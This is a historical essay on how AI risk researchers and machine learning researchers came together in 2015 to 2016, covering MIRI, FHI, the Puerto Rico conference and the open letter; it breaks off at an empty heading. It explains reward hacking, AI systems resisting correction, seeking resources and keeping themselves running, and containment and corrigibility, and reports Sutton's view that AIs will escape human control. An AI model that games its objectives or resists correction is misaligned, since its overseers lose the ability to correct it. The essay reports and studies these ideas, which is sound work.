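# How AI risk thinkers and machine learning researchers came together, 2015 to 2017

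## Who were the AI risk thinkers, and how far were they from machine learning in 2014?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harmful accidents from artificial intelligence (AI). One part of it, alignment, aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In 2014 hardly anyone worked on alignment full-time, and the few who did relied mostly on mathematics, logic and philosophy. They had little to do with machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn their behaviour from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules.

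The AI risk thinkers were the writers and small institutes that argued before 2015 that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most machine learning researchers, who worked in universities and increasingly in companies, had never looked into the argument. The two groups came together from 2015 to 2017 through a conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter, a grants programme, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and new safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

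The AI risk thinkers worried most about a capable system with a badly specified objective. The designer of a machine learning system writes an objective function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. The formula rarely captures everything the designer cares about, so a system can score well in a way the designer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the AI risk thinkers feared the same failure in a system better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of an AI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. Such a system could understand what its makers meant, as the charity evaluator GiveWell stressed in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*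 (2015), and still pursue the flawed goal exactly as they wrote it.

### The institutes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, worked on mathematical theories of safe AI. It began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and in April hired two more, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), it raised $1,237,557 that year and released 14 technical papers and reports.

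Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened at Oxford in 2005, was larger, but AI was only one of its subjects. In April 2014 it had a budget of about £700,000 and 12 staff, including nine researchers, according to Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*. More than 80% of the money came from industry and academic funders, and most of the researchers had to fit their work to the funders' wishes. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute drew on philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom's background was in physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy, according to RSA's *Professor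 Nick Bostrom*.

The other two institutes barely existed yet. In 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees had set out to create the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, to study extinction risks from AI, biotechnology and climate change. According to Beckstead, all three had other full-time jobs in April 2014 and the research had not begun. CSER says its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, with Tallinn among its five founders, as CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported. Volunteers ran FLI at first. Tallinn also provided part of the matching money for MIRI's summer fundraiser.

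In July 2015, Soares estimated in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment a year earlier. The staff lists include three technical researchers at MIRI and two at FHI, so the exact figure varies slightly depending on whom one counts.

### What machine learning had just achieved

Machine learning researchers were excited about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure shows it examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012) described a network with 60 million such numbers, trained on more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for fewer than one in five test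 photographs, considerably better than any earlier method. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman explained in slides for a January 2015 talk (*Intelligence Explosion*) that researchers had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to make them work.

A year later DeepMind, a London company, joined deep learning to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a network the four most recent screens of an old video game, shrunk and in grey, along with changes in the score. They told it nothing about the rules. The network estimates a quantity called $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect if it makes joystick move $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well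 as possible afterwards. The true values obey an equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward that follows the move, $s'$ is the situation that comes next, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over what might happen. At first the network's estimates are random, so the two sides of the equation differ. After each move, the training procedure computes the right-hand side from the reward just received and the network's estimate for the next screen, then adjusts the network to narrow the gap. The network trains on random samples from a memory of past play, because consecutive screens are too alike to learn from efficiently. Performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched this memory off, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

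DeepMind used the same network design and settings for seven games. The system beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. By February 2015 DeepMind had extended the approach to 49 games, performing at a level comparable to a professional games tester.

Parts of the Atari paper come close to the worry about objectives. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1, so that one setting would suit all the games. The agent was in effect trained on a stand-in for the score. They warned that this could hurt play, since the agent couldn't tell a large reward from a small one. The paper also mentions an earlier program whose strategies had exploited design flaws in several Atari games. Mnih and colleagues treated both as ordinary engineering matters and did not connect them with any wider risk.

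### A theorem with nothing to run

MIRI's research was very different. One of its main problems in 2013 concerned "tiling" agents, which create similar or improved versions of themselves that then do the same. The problem was how the original agent could trust its successors to keep its goals. *Tiling Agents*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a setting in which this trust has to come from formal proof.

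Suppose agent A will build agent B only if A can prove that everything B does will be safe, and B takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. A must then prove that any action B can prove safe really is safe. If A and B reason from the same axioms, A has to prove that its own axioms are reliable.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. The notation $\Box P$ means "the system can prove $P$". By the theorem, any system that proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$ also proves $P$. A system that could prove its own proofs reliable in general would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. A can still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only trust one with even weaker axioms, so each successor would lose reasoning power. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

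The problem was real and lasted for years. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but twelve years later *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) was still sketching basic positive results for such agents. A machine learning researcher in 2014, though, could do very little with the problem, because it offered no data to train on and no score to improve. Researchers who doubted the Atari result could build the network and watch it play, whereas testing the tiling work meant checking a proof.

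Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student working on machine learning, told MIRI much the same in January 2014. In notes of the conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt observed that people tend to work on what they can evaluate, and doubted that decision theory, the study of rational choice and another of MIRI's specialities, was likely to be relevant to AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, complained that AI researchers would say human-level AI was 300 years away, then admit when questioned that they had never studied the matter.

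The two sides also disagreed about whether the worry made sense. In October 2013 Muehlhauser and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky met Steinhardt, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) released, Yudkowsky describes an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them without making anyone happier.

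Amodei found this odd. An AI needs a detailed model of what pleases people to make them smile, and he didn't see why anyone would pair such a model with so brittle a goal. Steinhardt thought a system that fragile would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI in the example understands the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers are the ones who are mistaken, because they know only that its behaviour worked the last 10,000 times. A learning system can notice and correct a false belief because it sooner or later produces a wrong prediction, but a wrong goal produces no such error.

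They also differed over the remedy. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, according to MIRI's summary of disagreements (2014). Yudkowsky replied that thousands of successful trials guarantee little once conditions change, and that superintelligence would change many conditions at once. Neither persuaded the other, but their views were closer than this exchange suggests. Steinhardt accepted that giving an AI the right goals was a real problem, and pointed to early research in which a system infers what an expert driver wants from how they drive.

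### Earlier contact

Leading AI researchers had considered the risk as a group once before. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, with Selman as co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists prominent machine learning researchers among the participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, but nobody from MIRI or FHI.

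After months of discussion and a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, the chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The panel was equally sceptical about large-scale loss of control, and suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the same interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*) records a shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. The AI risk thinkers wanted similar research, but out of concern about catastrophe. The report is the two chairs' summary and does not give individual panellists' views.

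Selman recalled in the 2015 slides that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Selman thought that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds by 2015, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

The two groups also had weaker links. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the keynote at another in 2013. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, set out a long-running programme at Stanford that grew from the AAAI panel. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) judged that two of the programme's 18 example research areas amounted to the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but added that there was no word on when anyone would study them.

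Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, changed the public conversation. He had begun a book about existential risk in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests, possibly leading to human extinction.

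Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but many of the replies to it missed its argument. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, complained that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were common. GiveWell looked for sophisticated counterarguments, including those in an online discussion at Edge.org, and found them largely unconvincing. It noted that many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, which Bostrom's argument does not need. The headline "Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry", on the front page of the University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015), reflected a common mood.

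### Four kinds of engagement

A famous book can make a subject look busier than it is. To judge whether machine learning researchers were taking part, one has to ask what they actually did. Engagement can mean any of four things:

- signing a public statement;
- taking a grant to work on the subject;
- publishing research on it;
- holding a full-time safety post.

These require very different levels of commitment, from a signature that takes minutes to a full-time post that can redirect a career. Some were barely available in 2014. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, the institute's 2015 grants programme was the first peer-reviewed one in the world for AI safety, so researchers had almost nowhere to apply for such a grant the year before.

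Several obstacles can hold back engagement at once. The binding barrier is the one whose removal would by itself have produced more engagement, while removing the others would not. For example, a village library might have no visitors, a locked door, no sign on the road, and old books. A new sign and new books would bring in no readers while the door stayed locked, but unlocking it would bring in a few. The locked door is therefore the binding barrier, and once it is open, the missing sign may become the next one. The barrier can also vary with the kind of engagement. Whatever kept a professor from signing a letter may have had little to do with what kept a graduate student from making a career of the subject.

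## What happened at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015?

About 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then less than a year old, organised it. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational help, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

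The scientific organising committee had 11 members, nine of them from AI. The nine included DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as well as Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig of Google. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, were also members, as were Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London. The other two were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI. Nobody from MIRI or FHI sat on the committee, and an AI professor probably found an invitation from its members harder to dismiss than one from those institutes.

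FLI admitted no journalists and did not publicise the meeting until it was over. It also imposed what it called Chatham House rules. These normally let people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. Under FLI's stricter version, nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission.

### The programme

There were five sessions of about three hours each.

| When | Session | Speakers |
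|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Overview of the four themes | Ryan Calo (law), Brynjolfsson (economics), Richard Sutton (building human-level AI), Russell (the long-term future) |
| Saturday, 4 to 7 pm | The economic impact of AI | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Sunday morning | Creating human-level AI: how and when? | Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| Sunday, 4 to 7 pm | Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? | Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn, Elon Musk |
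| Monday morning | Law and ethics of autonomous systems | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

The Sunday afternoon session came closest to covering technical safety research, though none of the five sessions was devoted to it. Its listed questions included whether anyone could contain a very capable AI and whether "friendly AI", an older name for AI with goals that are good for people, was possible. Monday's session included the question of how to make autonomous systems do what we want, alongside others about liability, crime and military law.

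The timetable also separated most of the people building AI from the discussion of what it might do. Hassabis, George and Mitchell spoke on Sunday morning, but the organisers deferred everything about machines' goals and ethics to the afternoon. The afternoon's speakers were a philosopher, a computer scientist who worked mainly on reasoning and planning, and two entrepreneurs. Its panel included Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. Anyone could still have raised safety in the general discussions, or in the breakout sessions on the beach, which had more than two hours on each of the two full days.

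### What the speakers brought

Most of the technical safety content in the published slides is in Russell's overview talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. Russell shared the AI risk thinkers' worry about capable systems with badly specified objectives, and explained why such a system might be hard to correct. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, and acquires more computers and money, so a system with the wrong goal has reasons to resist correction.

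Russell also argued that if a designer leaves some human values out of the objective, the best policy often pushes those values to extremes. Suppose a firm scores a delivery robot on speed alone. Noise doesn't affect the score, so the robot will make any amount of noise to save one second.

Russell then discussed possible remedies and found problems with several. Engineers might seal a system off from the world, but not completely if anyone is to use it. They might restrict it to answering questions, but a superintelligent question-answerer may need something like an agent inside it to direct its computations. They might have one superintelligent system check the design of another before anyone switches it on. This helps only if checking an agent that makes very good decisions is easier than making equally good decisions, a question he left open.

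Russell's main proposal was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine could learn what people value by working out which reward function would explain their observed behaviour. He also sketched a cooperative variant, in which machines and people act in the same environment. The aim is to learn a reward function for which the Nash equilibria, the outcomes where no party gains by changing only its own strategy, are the best ones for the humans. The machine starts out broadly uncertain about what humans want and is averse to risk, so it explores cautiously. Russell wanted researchers to work out how much people could lose, depending on how wrong the machine's estimate was and how intelligent it was.

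He listed obvious difficulties: people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ. But there is a vast amount of evidence about how people behave and how others react, and even quite unintelligent robots will need to understand human preferences to work in homes. This gave a machine learning researcher far more to work with than the Löbian obstacle did, because human behaviour is data and a system that predicts it badly can be improved.

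Selman was less sure that the field could agree, and wrote in his slides for the Sunday session that there was "no consensus on what should be done" about human-level AI. He compared AI with genetic engineering, where biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed to limit their own experiments. Those experiments put the researchers themselves at immediate risk, and physical containment removed much of that risk. Selman thought AI researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that watch a running system. Russell cited the same 1975 meeting more hopefully, in answer to people who say that nobody can control research.

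The two other machine learning researchers whose slides are relevant had different concerns. Mitchell's talk *Raising a Computer* described NELL, a program that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010. It began with a list of categories and relations and about a dozen examples of each. From these it learned phrases that signal a fact, used the phrases to find new facts, and used those facts to learn more phrases. By the time of the talk it had 90 million candidate beliefs. It also learned rules, for example that an athlete who plays for a team probably plays that team's sport. Mitchell hoped to give NELL goals, self-directed activity and eventually a robot body, and his slides don't discuss safety.

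Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, took human-level AI seriously but disagreed with the AI risk thinkers about trying to control it. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 10% that it would never come, and told the audience to take the possibility into account in their career plans. He said that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He argued that a slave works against its will and would stop if not forced, which makes the slave and its owner adversaries, so a superintelligent slave would be a superintelligent adversary. He thought that people should share power with AIs through legal, political and social arrangements, and accept that ordinary humans would become less important.

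This objection works best against a system that already has its own aims and is held back by force. Russell proposed giving the machine aims that fit human ones from the start, which would leave less to restrain. But Sutton also expected that the AIs would not all be under human control, whatever their designers intended, and inverse reinforcement learning doesn't help if a developer chooses not to use it.

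Tallinn's talk was partly about how such conversations had begun. He recalled seeing Hassabis present his research at a conference in early 2011 and walking up to him afterwards, because Tallinn thought AI companies should know the safety argument. The conversation eventually led Tallinn to invest in DeepMind. At least one important link between the two groups had formed almost four years before they met in San Juan.

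### Who was there

FLI published two records of who attended, and they differ. The booklet of biographies, Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 entries, whereas the caption of the group photograph names 79 people. Seventy-two people are in both. Five have a biography but are missing from the caption: Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, Russell's student Nicholas Hay, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, Betsy Masiello of Google and the investor Luke Nosek. They may have missed the photograph or the whole conference. Seven people are only in the caption, including the writer Sam Harris and the Tesla engineer JB Straubel. That makes 84 names in all. (The caption isn't a perfect record of who stood where, either. Anthony Aguirre of FLI took the picture and was edited into it.)

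The table below puts each of the 77 people with biographies in one category, based only on the biography. Anyone who had founded, led or worked for MIRI, FHI, CSER or FLI counts under the risk institutes. Looser affiliations don't qualify, so Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, counts as an economist. Anyone else whose biography mentions their own work in machine learning counts under machine learning, and the remaining people count under their main occupation.

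| Background | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk institutes | 19 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Tegmark |
| Machine learning | 14 | Mitchell, Sutton, Thomas Dietterich, Ilya Sutskever |
| Other AI and computer science | 16 | Selman, Rossi, Hassabis, Paul Christiano |
| Industry, investors and funders | 12 | Musk, Suleyman, Nosek |
| Law and ethics | 8 | Calo, Vladeck, Wendell Wallach |
| Economics | 5 | Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Hanson |
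| Other | 3 | Koch |

The machine learning figure depends on how strictly one counts. Machine learning is the main subject for nine of the 14: Mitchell, Sutton, Dietterich, Sutskever, Russell, Osborne, Steinhardt, Adrian Weller and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. The other five, including Legg, mention it alongside other work. The rule also misses people whose biographies are brief or emphasize something else. Hassabis, for example, ran the company that built the Atari system, but his biography describes neuroscience, video games and "general AI".

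Deep learning, the fastest-moving part of the field, was much less well represented. Only Sutskever, a Google researcher and co-author of the 2012 ImageNet paper, listed neural networks as a research focus. Michele Reilly, who ran a machine learning company, mentioned a recent interest in trying mathematical methods on deep learning systems. DeepMind's founders knew the technology well, and 11 of the 77 worked for Google or DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. But several of the 11 were there as managers, lawyers or policy staff.

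The best-known deep learning researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, are on neither list. Andrew Ng, who had taken part in the AAAI panel in 2009, is also missing, but Mitchell and Dietterich, who had been on the same panel, did attend. Horvitz and Norvig are on neither list even though they helped to organise the conference, so a missing name is weak evidence of disapproval. FLI did not publish the names of people who declined an invitation.

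Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané are also on neither list. They wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the following year with Christiano and Steinhardt, who both attended.

Nine of the people in San Juan were especially important to what came later. Christiano, Steinhardt, Owain Evans, Laurent Orseau and Viktoriya Krakovna all went on to do technical safety research. Legg supported such work at DeepMind, and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Daniel Dewey moved from FHI to grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. Howie Lempel was already investigating catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy when he attended. Only Legg, of the nine, appears on the published programme. Four of the nine were graduate students: Christiano in theoretical computer science, Steinhardt in machine learning, Krakovna in statistics and Evans in philosophy.

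The conference's effect on their careers is easy to overstate, because it can't have introduced Krakovna, Dewey, Steinhardt, Legg or Lempel to AI risk. Krakovna had already co-founded FLI, and Dewey was working on AI risk at Oxford. Steinhardt had argued about the subject with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. The conference might have introduced Sutskever to the subject, but his biography mentions only his research.

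The meeting did put such people in contact with senior academics and a source of money. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out an agenda for the field. Russell was an AI professor, Dewey an FHI researcher and Tegmark FLI's co-founder. Musk announced a $10 million donation for safety research at the end of the conference. In *AI Risk Why and How*, Krakovna names the leaders of seven projects that the donation helped to fund. Five of those leaders are in the booklet: Dietterich, Evans, Fallenstein, Rossi and Russell.

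### A quick consensus?

In July 2015, Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote for MIRI that the atmosphere had been "electric". He had expected to field objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found that attendees quickly reached a consensus and wanted to work on a response. He thought people might one day see the conference as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment.

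Conn (2015) wrote in FLI's review of its year that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed" an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. A participant's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) confirms that the letter circulated at the conference and that this participant signed it, but doesn't indicate how many others did.

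Both accounts come from interested parties. Soares was writing the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser, to supporters who would like to hear that their cause had reached a turning point, and FLI was describing its own event. Neither is likely to have invented the good mood, and Soares's surprise is believable, since MIRI staff were used to a cooler reception. But the organisers had chosen whom to invite, and a quarter of the people with biographies came from the risk institutes and needed no persuading. Even if all 77 signed, only about 30 signatures would have come from people in machine learning, other AI or computer science.

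The consensus was also modest. Soares described agreement that "many challenges lie ahead", which someone could accept without believing that AI might end in catastrophe. Mitchell could have signed a call for more robust AI and continued his work on NELL. Selman's remark that researchers had no agreed plan fits this reading, as does the skepticism outside the conference. Ten months later, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent researchers still found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

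An account by a machine learning researcher with no stake in the institutes would be better evidence. Sutton's and Mitchell's slides are only a partial substitute, because speakers prepare slides before a discussion, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. They do show that two of the most senior machine learning researchers present arrived with priorities very different from MIRI's.

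FLI's secrecy rule makes the rest hard to recover. Most speakers posted their talks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), and the programme links to slides for all of the 17 except Calo, Vladeck, Hassabis and Musk. So there is no public text of what Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said about how and when human-level AI would arrive, or of what Musk said about an intelligence explosion shortly before he gave $10 million. The panels and the conversations on the beach, where a sceptic would most likely have spoken up, left no public record. FLI wanted the rule so that people would talk candidly, and it may well have worked. Professors could admit they were worried without being reported in a newspaper, but any who thought the whole idea was silly could also keep that view out of the papers.

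## What did the open letter ask for, and what did the grants behind it achieve?

FLI published the open letter on 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended. Galef (2015) announced it for the institute that day in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. FLI's website now dates the letter 28 October 2015, the date of a later upload.

In the four-paragraph letter, Russell and colleagues first describe AI's recent successes, such as speech recognition and machine translation, and explain that small improvements had become valuable enough to attract ever more investment. They then recommend more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and refer to a longer document for examples. They end by calling such research important, timely and possible today.

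The only hint of danger in the letter is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The words superintelligence, extinction and catastrophe don't appear. Signing it didn't commit anyone to slow down, accept regulation or do any of the research. The closest thing to a demand is the clause "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which engineers were unlikely to object to.

Reporters nevertheless read the letter as a warning. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* had a headline with no basis in the letter and ended with Stephen Hawking's fear of an AI that redesigns itself ever faster. Selman, who had contributed to the letter, disliked such coverage. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he explained that the researchers wanted to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems, such as systems that reach their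 goals in ways nobody anticipated. He called superintelligence "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna was also alarmed that reporters had written about little else. Yet Musk, who had signed the same four-paragraph letter as Selman, said when he announced his donation that same week that one could construct scenarios from which human civilisation does not recover.

### The research priorities

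The longer document is far more specific, and divides the research into short-term and long-term priorities. Russell and colleagues wrote it with comments from Hassabis, Horvitz, Dietterich, Muehlhauser and many others.

The short-term part covers economics, law and computer science, and much of it is unrelated to machines escaping control. The economic questions include which jobs machines will take over first and whether GDP will still be a good measure of prosperity in a heavily automated economy. The legal questions include liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the United States each year, carmakers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. The computer science is divided into verification, validity, security and control, and the long-term part uses the same four headings.

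Verification means proving that a system has certain properties. Programmers had done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking it mathematically against a precise description of what it should do. AI systems are harder to verify, because whether they behave correctly depends on surroundings that the designer only partly knows. Learning makes verification harder still. Theorists can prove that a learned rule will probably be approximately correct, but mostly in unrealistically simple settings, and even there a meaningful guarantee requires too much data to be practical. The long-term example is a system that rewrites itself many times and has to trust each new version. Such a system faces a problem that MIRI calls the Löbian obstacle, which Russell and colleagues explained through Gödel's closely related incompleteness theorem. They did not know whether anyone could overcome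 it.

Validity is about what a correct proof can miss. A proof about an AI system has the form

$$\phi \Rightarrow \psi$$

where $\phi$ is a set of assumptions about the environment and $\psi$ is a set of requirements on the system's behaviour. The proof can hold and the system can still do harm, for either of two reasons. The assumptions may be false: engineers might prove that a car always stops for pedestrians its camera can see, and then somebody drives it in fog. Or the requirements may be wrong. Russell and colleagues take an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its container, so it dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof will catch this mistake, because "what people want" has no formal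 definition against which anyone could check $\psi$.

The vacuum cleaner's behavior is an example of reward hacking, which is a more serious problem in the long term. Russell and colleagues thought a very capable reinforcement learning agent might manipulate its reward signal or take control of it directly. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one possible answer, as Russell had in San Juan.

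The discussion of security begins with ordinary hackers and software flaws like Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014. In the long-term part, the possible attacker is the AI system itself. If nobody has solved validity and control, engineers may want to run a powerful system inside a "container" that limits the harm it can do, and to design the container and the system together.

Research on control is about whether people can still correct a system after switching it on. One short-term problem is how a self-driving car should hand over to its driver. The long-term problem is the resistance to correction that Russell had described at the conference. MIRI's researchers and Armstrong had called systems that don't resist "corrigible". Russell and colleagues thought both theoretical and practical work on corrigibility looked feasible. They also suggested experiments with simple systems that seek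 resources or try to keep running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that even a small chance of human-level AI justified a modest investment in research, as long as the chance was not negligible, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. It did not claim that human-level AI was near. It added that Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is a little generous, because a policy pays out if the house burns, whereas nobody in 2015 could promise that research done then would help with systems built decades later.

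### Little deep learning, and a fair amount of MIRI

The phrase "deep learning" never appears in the document, and the main text mentions neural networks only once, in a remark that some people had worked on verifying them. This is a strange gap in a 2015 agenda, because deep learning was by then behind most of the successes that the letter praised.

MIRI researchers wrote or co-wrote eight of the 85 references in Russell and colleagues' paper, all eight cited in the long-term section. They support much of that section's material on self-modifying systems, decision theory and corrigibility. Russell and colleagues also quote the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and propose that new research could "extend or critique" MIRI's approach.

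For a deep learning researcher looking for a project, the most useful part of the document would have been a few sentences under long-term validity. They are about how a concept that a machine has learned from examples will carry over to radically new situations. According to the document, little work existed on this question. It doesn't propose a first experiment, a dataset or a way to measure progress, so the researcher would still have had to design the project.

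Some readers took even this cautious agenda as an attack. Between their draft of 23 January and the version AI Magazine printed at the end of the year, Russell and colleagues added a paragraph rejecting the description "anti-AI".

### From 70 signatures to 11,000

The first signatories were mostly specialists. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers on 11 January. Three days later, the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) referred to hundreds of researchers. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed the letter by Russell and colleagues in its Winter 2015 issue. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives 8,600, and the institute's page for the letter now shows 11,251.

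The later totals include people who were not AI researchers. According to the editor's note in AI Magazine, signatories described themselves as journalists, filmmakers, artists and health-care professionals, among many other things. The growth from 70 to 11,000 signatories therefore mainly reflects how widely the letter circulated.

The early names are more informative. The magazine printed about 110 of them, including Mitchell and three deep learning researchers who were not on the conference lists: Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Sutton and Ng are not among the printed names, but either may be further down the full list.

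The signatories agreed that research on robust and beneficial AI was worthwhile, and that research ranged from tax policy to superintelligence. A signature is good evidence that someone fears catastrophe only if people without that fear would be much less likely to sign. Suppose that 10% of researchers fear catastrophe, and that 95% of them would sign such a letter, along with 80% of the other researchers. Fewer than 12% of the signatories would then fear catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but for any text that nearly everyone can accept, the share of signatories who fear catastrophe will be close to the share among all researchers.

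Etzioni was one of the first signatories, although he openly mocked the fear of machine intelligence. In 2016 he asked fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 respondents chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Russell, whose name is first on the letter, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not even addressed Bostrom's argument. They were right that a survey about timing can't show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, and three quarters of the respondents expected one eventually.

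The signatures show that senior machine learning researchers were willing to appear publicly on the same list as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in support of research that included the control of very capable AI. This made the subject more respectable and helped bring in money.

### Ten million dollars

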